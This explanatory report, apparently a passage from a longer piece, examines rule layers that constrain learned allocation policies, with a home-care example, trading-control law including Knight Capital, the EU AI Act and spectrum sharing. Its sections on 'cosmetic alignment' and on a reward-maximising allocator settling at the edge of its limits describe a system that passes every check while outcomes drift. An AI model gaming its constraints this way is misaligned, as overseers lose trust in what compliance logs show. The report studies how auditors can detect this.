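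These were long records of coding sessions, and the researchers designed the alterations to be hard to spot. An auditor might do better with short decision records that always have the same fields. Neither this study nor the one in *Brain API* tested whether auditors using a rule layer's records can find decisions that harmed someone.

### Six properties that people call auditability

Liu's experiment with self-made rules showed how they can hold a policy back. Liu also studied what an auditor can learn from such rules when they only describe a policy, splitting auditability into six properties and testing each separately.

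| Property | What the test checks | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trace integrity | Nobody has edited the log, and replaying it gives the same results | Why the policy acted as it did |
| Lossless coding | Software can restore a compressed log exactly | What the policy has learned |
| Rule coverage | The extracted rules apply to new situations | Whether the policy's choices are good |
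| Behavioural agreement | Two policies choose the same action in new situations | Whether they share a common strategy |
| Composition quality | A policy built from several sets of rules performs well | Whether it resolves conflicts in the best way |
| Value-model reliability | Estimates of action values hold up on new data | Whether a policy that combines those estimates will work |

Two policies can act differently even when the rules extracted from them agree. Liu compared two policies trained separately on the same pole-balancing task. The extracted rule sets overlapped by 58% and recommended the same action in all 77 situations that both covered. But in 10,000 new states, the policies chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, about what chance would give with two actions.

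One of these policies balanced the pole for the full 500 steps, while the other averaged 131, yet the extracted rules gave worryingly little sign that the two behaved differently. The rules may have been too coarse. They sorted each of the four measurements of the cart and pole into four ranges, which gives only 256 situations. Two policies can share a rule for a situation and still act differently in most of the states it contains. Liu did not test this explanation.

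The finding comes from one pair of policies on a simple task. Its rules came from observing the policies, whereas a rule layer imposes rules on them. The finding is therefore a reason to distrust a readable summary of the allocator offered in place of the allocator itself, but it gives no reason to doubt that the wound rule blocks what it forbids. Liu recommends reporting the six results separately, because an average could hide a failure.

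### The same rules, but unequal treatment

Two groups of patients can face the same rules and get different care, because the rules leave the allocator a choice. In an invented example, 200 patients with open wounds ask for help in a town and another 200 in the villages around it. The wound rule allows either a nurse visit or a hospital referral. The allocator sends nurses to 180 of the town patients (90%) and 100 of the village patients (50%), and refers the rest to hospital.

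Every decision obeys the wound rule, so a count of violations gives zero for both groups. The gap between the groups comes entirely from the choices the rule leaves to the allocator. It is too large to attribute to chance, with a 95% confidence interval of about 32 to 48 percentage points.

de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz call a broader version of this problem *cosmetic alignment*. The system passes every check, but its results drift away from what the organisation intended.

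The gap alone doesn't show that the allocator treats similar patients differently. The table gives two possible breakdowns of the same totals.

| Nurse visits | Town | Villages |
|---|---|---|
| *If village wounds are more severe* | | |
| Mild wounds | 171 of 180 (95%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Severe wounds | 9 of 20 (45%) | 81 of 180 (45%) |
| *If wounds are equally severe in both places* | | |
| Mild wounds | 98 of 100 (98%) | 68 of 100 (68%) |
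| Severe wounds | 82 of 100 (82%) | 32 of 100 (32%) |

In the first breakdown, patients with similar wounds get the same treatment wherever they live. In the second, village patients are less likely to get a nurse at either level of severity. To tell the two breakdowns apart, an auditor must compare patients with similar needs and the same allowed set. The records therefore need to include severity and location, even though the wound rule uses neither.

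If the gap remains, the auditor can run a saved copy of the allocator on the village patients' records with "village" changed to "town". If the choices change, the allocator is using location directly. If they don't, it may be using something related, such as travel time, and the auditor can change that next. The agency then has to decide whether a long drive justifies sending someone to hospital. It should also compare how the patients fared, since some village patients may have done better in hospital.

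In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) studied human discretion in a similar way. They used records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers assigned households to emergency shelter or to scarcer transitional housing. They fitted decision trees, which are short series of yes-or-no questions, to recover a simple rule behind the assignments, then counted the cases where caseworkers departed from it.

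Caseworkers departed from the rule in favour of one of the two services more often when people had recently left that service and freed up places. They also departed from the rule more often on Mondays and early in the financial year. Pokharel and colleagues warn that staffing and intake schedules could explain the calendar pattern. An auditor could fit the same kind of tree to the allocator's choices within the allowed set. If the cases where it departed from the tree clustered on certain days or in certain places, they would be worth reading.

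Such departures are not necessarily mistakes. *Discretionary Trees* (2023), an earlier study of homelessness services, concluded that caseworkers could use their discretion skilfully and benefit vulnerable households overall. It estimated those benefits using machine-learning predictions that the caseworkers did not have.

Whether an override is justified can also depend on when it is used. Pokharel and colleagues model a caseworker who has a limited number of overrides. The best strategy is to use one only if the gain is at least as large as the expected value of saving it. Suppose a coordinator has one override for two days, and using it tomorrow would gain that day's patient 0, 1 or 5 points with equal probability. Saving the override is worth 2 points on average, so the coordinator should not use it today for a patient who would gain 1. An identical patient tomorrow should get it, because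 there is no later day to save it for. An auditor who compared only the two patients would think the coordinator had treated them arbitrarily.

### Errors in the facts

A decision record shows the data the rule layer used, which may be wrong. Suppose 800 patients' files list a closed wound, but 40 of those wounds have reopened. The allocator can send assistants to all 40 patients, and the log will show no violations because the software checks the rule against the files.

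To find these errors, someone has to look at patients. A nurse who examined a random 100 of the 800 would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one of the reopened wounds. The nurse would have to examine each patient soon after the decision, because a wound closed on Monday may be open by Friday. If the nurse found none in 100, the true share of reopened wounds could still be as high as about 3.6%.

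The person who enters a fact may have a reason to enter it falsely. A coordinator who is short of nurses and controls the wound field can change the allowed set without changing a rule. If the system records who made each entry, an auditor can check whether wounds tend to be marked closed just before an assistant visit. It would be better to let only clinicians change the field.

### Options that never reach the rules

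The record in *Brain API* lists every rejected candidate, but not options that were never candidates. For example, it would not include nurse visits that the scheduling software dropped on a busy day.

de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz deal with this by keeping the step that draws up the candidates outside the learning system. That step has no learned parameters, and it gives every admissible candidate some chance of appearing. The log stores the full list of candidates, their scores, the options that survived filtering and the final choice.

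The agency has only four options, so it could send all four to the rule layer every time. If no nurse was free, the rule layer would remove the nurse visit and record the reason. An auditor could then compare those entries with the nurses' rota. This wouldn't reveal an option that nobody had thought to include, such as a video call with a nurse, so people who know the service should review the list from time to time.

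How software presents the options can matter too. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz treat the order of the options and the explanations shown with them as part of the power to select. If the allocator recommends and a coordinator decides, the record should include the screen the coordinator saw. The coordinator may choose a hospital referral that appears at the top of the list, with a warning about nurse shortages beside it, for reasons that have little to do with the patient.

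### Settling at the edge of what the rules permit

A policy that maximises a reward will use any freedom the rules leave. Suppose a rule requires a nurse to reach every patient with an open wound within four hours, and the reward counts completed visits. At first, waits are spread evenly between zero and four hours. The allocator then learns to save driving time by letting requests from the same area build up, and waits are now spread evenly between three and four hours. The average wait has risen from 2 hours to 3.5, while compliance with the rule has stayed at 100%.

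The system has also become more fragile. In a 20-minute traffic jam, it would now break the rule for one patient in three, up from one in twelve.

An auditor can find this by checking how close decisions come to each limit as well as whether they exceed it. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz use a related measure, *governance debt*, for the tension between their learning system's objective and its limits. Their design also raises an alarm whenever the software must push the system's parameters back inside those limits. The agency could track how often the rules forbid the allocator's highest-ranked option, and treat an increase as a reason to examine the reward.

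A tighter limit would only move the cutoff. If the agency wants short waits, it should reward them and keep the four-hour rule as a backstop.

### What the layer costs the organisation

Apart from any loss in performance, someone has to keep the rules up to date. *Brain API* gives the example of a financial firm with one rule that keeps European personal data in Europe and another that sends sensitive financial data to a service in the United States. Wherever the firm sends a file containing both kinds of data, it breaks one of the rules. The conflict is similar to that of the patient who calls after 8 p.m. without a doctor's note.

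Rules also tend to become more complicated. The first version of the paper's rule language could only compare one field with one value, so it could express just 3 of 49 rules from a public library for managing software. With additions such as "every item in this list must...", it could express 28. In the first test of the extended language, 5 of 42 results were wrong, all involving exemptions. The team fixed these errors, but each addition makes the rules harder for a clinical manager to read.

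The agency can slow this growth by giving every exception an owner and an end date. The decision records show how often each exception changes an outcome, which gives the owner some evidence for deciding whether to renew it. An exception for floods may be worth keeping even if it goes unused for years.

Much of the work of making a system auditable costs about the same however few decisions an organisation makes. Kurz and Magg (2025), in *Compliant AI Infrastructure for Regulated Finance*, cite studies of Austrian finance in which compliance costs weighed more heavily on smaller firms. They propose recording every rule check and approval in a shared tamper-evident ledger, but they haven't tested this design with auditors. A small home-care agency would probably do better with a few rules and a simple table of decisions.

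The computing delay is usually trivial. Nian and colleagues report that one system for checking and logging agents' actions added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and less than 15 milliseconds in 95% of cases. Longer delays arise when the system wrongly stops an action, which it did for 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. At that rate, it would stop 12 of every 1,000 harmless actions. If the agency ran 1,000 a day and each stopped action took ten minutes to review, staff would spend two hours a day on them. The agency can reduce this by letting the layer pick another allowed option automatically and saving human review for cases where no allowed option is left.

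Separate ownership can also leave nobody responsible for the result. In the village case, the clinical lead wrote a sound rule, the data team built an allocator that follows it, and the coordinators booked what it selected. Each can truthfully say their part worked. Nian and colleagues want records to trace each action back to everyone and everything that contributed to it, but the system they tested mainly recorded the last step. Even a complete record wouldn't settle who should have noticed the gap. The agency should make one person answerable for what happens to patients across the whole system, with the authority to change both the rules and the allocator.

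Detailed records can also make people too confident. Dai and colleagues asked their model readers to label which of their evidence rested on something other than the agent's own words, and the models overestimated the share that did by 18 to 55 percentage points. A manager who sees thousands of entries marked "compliant" could easily make the same mistake. Reports to managers should put "no violations in the layer's log" next to the results of the other checks, such as the nurse's examinations and the comparison with payroll, and say so if nobody has done them.

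### Using a policy that people can read

An outcome audit can find a gap like the one between the town and the villages, but it can't always explain it, because the allocator's reasons are spread across thousands of numbers. Another answer is to replace the allocator with a policy simple enough to read. For patients with open wounds, it might be a decision tree with three branches:

1. If the wound is mild, send a nurse.
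2. If the wound is severe and a nurse can arrive within 30 minutes, send a nurse.
3. Otherwise, refer the patient to hospital.

An auditor reading the tree could see at once why village patients with severe wounds go to hospital more often, and the clinical lead could argue about the 30 minutes. The tree could still be unfair, and it depends on the wound field as much as the allocator does, but people can challenge its reasons before anyone has collected 400 cases.

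The tree has to make the decisions itself. If the agency keeps the allocator and fits a tree to its past choices, the tree only summarises those choices, and the allocator may decide differently from the tree for the next patient. Liu's two policies show how badly such a summary can mislead. A tree with hundreds of branches would also lose most of the advantage, because nobody could keep all of it in mind.

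A simple decision tree may choose worse than the allocator for some patients, and the agency can estimate the difference from old records before it switches. The rules already remove two of the four options for patients with open wounds, so the allocator may add little. If the tree does nearly as well, the agency has little reason to keep a policy that nobody can read. If the allocator does much better, the agency can keep it and pay for regular outcome audits.

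## Where does the law require separate controls?

The clearest requirement is in securities trading. In the United States and the European Union, firms must check automated orders against preset limits before the orders reach a market. The EU's AI Act covers many more kinds of decision, but it doesn't require a rule layer, and its duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

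### The US market access rule

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted the market access rule in 2010. It applies to any broker that can send orders straight to an exchange or lets its customers do so. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), the broker needs controls "reasonably designed" to block an order if

- it would take the customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit
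- its price or size is out of line, or it looks like a duplicate
- the customer or the broker may not trade that security
- it fails any other legal requirement that applies before an order goes out.

The first check depends on earlier orders as well as the current one. Suppose a customer has a limit of $10 million and has already used $9.8 million. An order for $300,000 may be ordinary in size and price, but the broker must reject it.

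SEC staff explain in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that the rule covers both orders a trader enters by hand and orders a computer generates. A broker that replaced a hand-written trading program with a learned policy would therefore still need the same checks.

The checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". Only the broker may adjust a limit during the day, so a customer whose algorithm keeps hitting its credit limit can't raise that limit. The broker may use software from an exchange or another independent supplier, as long as the broker controls it. The broker may also, by contract, let a customer run some of the legal checks if that customer is a registered broker with better access to the end client. It can't hand over the financial limits this way, and it remains responsible for the whole system.

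The rule separates the limits from the customer more clearly than from the broker's own traders. When a broker trades with its own money, the rule doesn't assign the limits to a particular department or require the checks to run as a separate program.

The broker must review how well the controls work at least once a year and document the review. Its chief executive must also certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. SEC staff expect the broker to be able to show why it chose each threshold and how the threshold meaningfully limits the broker's exposure, which a $10 billion limit for a small customer would not do.

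### How Knight Capital's controls failed

On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital sent millions of mistaken orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the errors to the firm's router, a program that split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The case is useful evidence about where controls have to sit, though not about the risks of learning, because the router ran ordinary code.

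Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when a parent order was complete, without retesting the function. In July 2012, a technician installed new code on only seven of the router's eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. On 1 August, orders with that setting activated Power Peg on the eighth server, and it kept sending child orders because it no longer had a working counter.

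From 212 parent orders, the router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had several controls at the time.

| Control | Why it didn't stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Checks on orders before they reached the router | The fault arose inside the router, after these checks |
| A cap on how far an order's price could be from the market price | It limited price, not quantity, and didn't cover these orders, which arrived before the market opened |
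| A $2 million limit on the account where the unmatched trades collected | Knight hadn't linked it to anything that could block an order |
| A screen showing the firm's positions | It gave no alerts, didn't display the limits and lagged when volume was high |
| 97 automatic emails about the fault before the market opened | Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them |

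The unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, over 3,000 times the limit on that account. The limit worked only if someone watching the screen remembered and enforced it.

A check at the router's exit could have caught the fault. Suppose a customer orders 1,000 shares and the router sends child orders for 100 each. Every child order would pass a size limit, but a check on the running total would block the eleventh because the first ten already add up to 1,000. The SEC cites a comparison of orders entering and leaving the router as an example of a control Knight lacked. The home-care agency would have the same gap if it checked the allocator's choice against the wound rule but let the scheduling software swap staff afterwards.

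Knight's staff then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg there too. They had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router from the market.

Knight's initial assessment of its controls, made before the loss, mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, so it was poorly suited to finding missing ones. Knight had also responded narrowly to earlier errors. In October 2011, a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system without checking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

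The chief executive's certificate was also defective because it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

### What the EU trading rules add

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets more specific controls for firms that use trading algorithms. A firm must limit the price, value and volume of its orders and the number of messages it sends. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This might have stopped Knight's faulty trading in less than 45 minutes. The firm must also be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately.

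A firm may release an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the release, and a designated person must authorise it. This is a good model for other rule layers because the exception leaves the rule unchanged. For example, the agency could let an assistant treat one patient during a flood without editing the wound rule for everyone else.

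The trader and an independent risk function must both monitor the algorithm in real time, and alerts must come within five seconds. Firms must also compare their own trading logs with records from exchanges, brokers and others, much as the agency would compare its log with payroll.

The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), explains how supervisors should apply these rules. It distinguishes *hard blocks*, which traders may not override on their own, from *soft blocks*, which warn traders but let them proceed. Any change to a hard block should involve the risk management and compliance functions. Firms should also check the combined size of child orders against the parent order, a check Knight lacked.

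The briefing lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes after which a firm should consider new tests, and it warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a large untested change. It also advises firms to take account of trading signals from reinforcement learning and similar methods when they set limits. A limit can become unsuitable even if nobody edits it. For example, a cap of $1 million per order restrains a program that sends ten orders a day far more than one that sends ten thousand.

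ESMA recommends that firms code hard limits into the trading algorithm itself where possible, which doesn't fit well with the idea of a separate layer. The algorithm then can't skip the check, but a developer working on it could change the limit by accident. The EU approach relies more on separating the people who may change a limit than on separating the software.

### What supervisors still find

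In a 2024 review, ESMA and national supervisors found that most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but that practices differed and were not always robust.

FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists problems that the US industry body has found at brokers. Some changed limits during the day without approval or a written reason, or failed to reverse temporary increases. Others let an exchange set their thresholds, or exempted certain types of order from price checks. Some had no record of which controls their annual review had covered.

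Several of these failures come from how people edit limits. When a limit is quick to change, someone can easily raise it temporarily and forget to lower it again. FINRA recommends a process for approving such increases and returning limits to their original values, and software can do the second step automatically.

### When the AI Act's duties start

According to ESMA, AI-based algorithmic trading does not currently count as high-risk under the AI Act, so the field with the most explicit separate controls falls outside the Act's main duties. High-risk uses include recruitment, education, credit scoring and access to essential services. The home-care allocator would probably count as high-risk if a public authority used it to decide who was eligible for care. It is less clear whether a private agency's scheduling tool would count.

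In March 2026, Kaptein and colleagues wrote that the high-risk rules would take effect in August 2026. That was correct at the time, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since amended the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the old deadline.

Under the new dates in Article 113 of the Act, stand-alone high-risk systems must comply from 2 December 2027, and high-risk AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The law firm Cuatrecasas summarises these dates in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how to comply, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. Those standards may be more specific about separate controls than the Act is.

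### Would a rule layer satisfy the AI Act?

Kurz and Magg sort legal provisions into prohibitions, which forbid an outcome, and obligations, which require an action and evidence of it. A rule layer is well suited to prohibitions. The trading rules contain many prohibitions on particular orders. The four most relevant articles of the AI Act impose obligations, and a rule layer can meet only part of each.

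| Article | What it requires | What a rule layer contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, reduce them and test the result | Helps, by blocking known dangers |
| 12, logging | Record relevant events automatically | Can satisfy much of this if it logs every decision |
| 14, human oversight | Let people understand, monitor, override and stop the system | Helps, but doesn't supply the people or their means of stopping it |
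| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Perform accurately and withstand errors and attacks | Helps with robustness, but doesn't make the policy accurate |

Article 9 ranks removing a risk through design above warning people about it, and the wound rule is a design measure. But someone must first find the risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, such as a coordinator changing the wound field to get a booking through. The gap in nurse visits between the town and the villages would also need attention, even though every decision behind it obeyed the rules.

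For most systems, Article 12 specifies the purposes the logs must serve but not the exact fields they must contain. The agency might therefore comply with a log that left out the allowed set or the allocator's first preference, though that log would be much less useful to an auditor.

Article 14 requires that a person be able to intervene while the system is running, whereas people write the rules in advance. The agency would need to decide what its coordinators can override. They should be able to replace the allocator's choice of a nurse visit with a hospital referral, but that shouldn't automatically let them send an assistant. The EU procedure for releasing blocked orders shows how to keep the two powers separate.

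Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. A rule layer can limit the damage from a corrupted policy, since an allocator trained on poisoned data still couldn't send an assistant to a wound listed as open. The rule wouldn't help if the attacker changed the wound field. The article also covers systems that keep learning and whose outputs affect their later inputs. A rule layer can add to this feedback loop by limiting which outcomes the agency records.

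### Automated spectrum sharing

Radio regulators also limit how automated systems allocate frequencies. In the US Citizens Broadband Radio Service, federal users have first claim on a band of frequencies, followed by priority licence holders and then everyone else. Automated systems decide who may transmit without disturbing users with higher priority.

*From Spectrum Regulation to Computational Enforcement* (Navaneetha Krishnan and Harinisri, 2026) describes a prototype that applies such limits in a simulator. For each protected user, the software adds up the interference from every operator on overlapping frequencies. If the total exceeds the user's limit minus a safety margin, it suspends operators one at a time, starting with the one causing the most interference, until the total is low enough.

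Suppose the limit is 10, the margin is 2, and three operators contribute 5, 3 and 2. Their total of 10 exceeds the permitted 8. Suspending any one of them would be enough, and the software suspends the one contributing 5. The regulator's limit doesn't determine which operator has to stop, just as the wound rule doesn't determine who goes to hospital. In this study a fixed procedure makes that choice, so the study didn't test limits placed above a learned policy.

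In 2,000 simulated cases with heavy overlap, this method protected existing users every time and let 89.43% of operators transmit. Fixed licences also gave full protection but let only 49.97% transmit. A third method refuses everyone when the total is too high. The paper reports that at the strictest limit it let nobody transmit and protected no existing users, although silent operators can't cause interference. These results are harder to trust because the calculation seems to count violations before the refusal takes effect.

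The researchers are unusually clear about what their evidence supports.

| Claim | Status according to the study |
|---|---|
| Software can carry out a regulator's limits as explicit rules | Demonstrated |
| The same inputs give the same decision | Demonstrated |
| Records can show why the software suspended a particular operator | Demonstrated |
| The software detects a violation | Shown in a deliberately constructed case |
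| Suspending selected operators protects existing users and preserves substantial access | Measured in a simulator |
| The choice of whom to suspend is optimal, fair or hard to manipulate | Not established |
| The protection rates would hold in the real world | Not established |
| The measured delays match those of real enforcement | Not established |
| The $4 trillion benefit given in an earlier version is real | Not established |

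The earlier version had also reported 100% protection, but its simulator never deliberately put operators on protected frequencies, so the test was very unlikely to reveal a failure. The new tests left out conflicts between the rules of different authorities, which a working system would have to handle. Navaneetha Krishnan and Harinisri add that recording the rule and data behind a decision doesn't establish that the people affected can contest the decision.

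### Does disclosing the rules explain a decision?

EU data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in its February 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, and the person wanted to know how the firm had reached it.

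The Court held that the explanation must cover the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

Disclosing the rules would therefore be enough only when the rules decided the outcome. If they left only one option, the agency could name the rule and the fact that triggered it. But suppose a village patient with an open wound asks why she went to hospital instead of getting a nurse. The wound rule allowed both, so it explains only why no assistant came. The agency would also have to explain how the allocator used her data. It might rerun a saved copy of the allocator and find that she would have got a nurse if she had lived 20 minutes closer. Sending her the full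 set of rules would probably also fail the test of intelligibility.

The agency also couldn't refuse simply because its supplier regarded the allocator as a trade secret. The Court requires a company that claims trade secrecy to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

This right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A case could fall outside it if a coordinator really makes the decision, but nominal human involvement may not be enough. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

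Article 86 of the AI Act goes further for many high-risk systems. It covers decisions that people make based on a system's output, and gives those affected a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Cuatrecasas's list of postponed provisions omits Article 86 but includes the rules that define a high-risk system, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on the article before December 2027.
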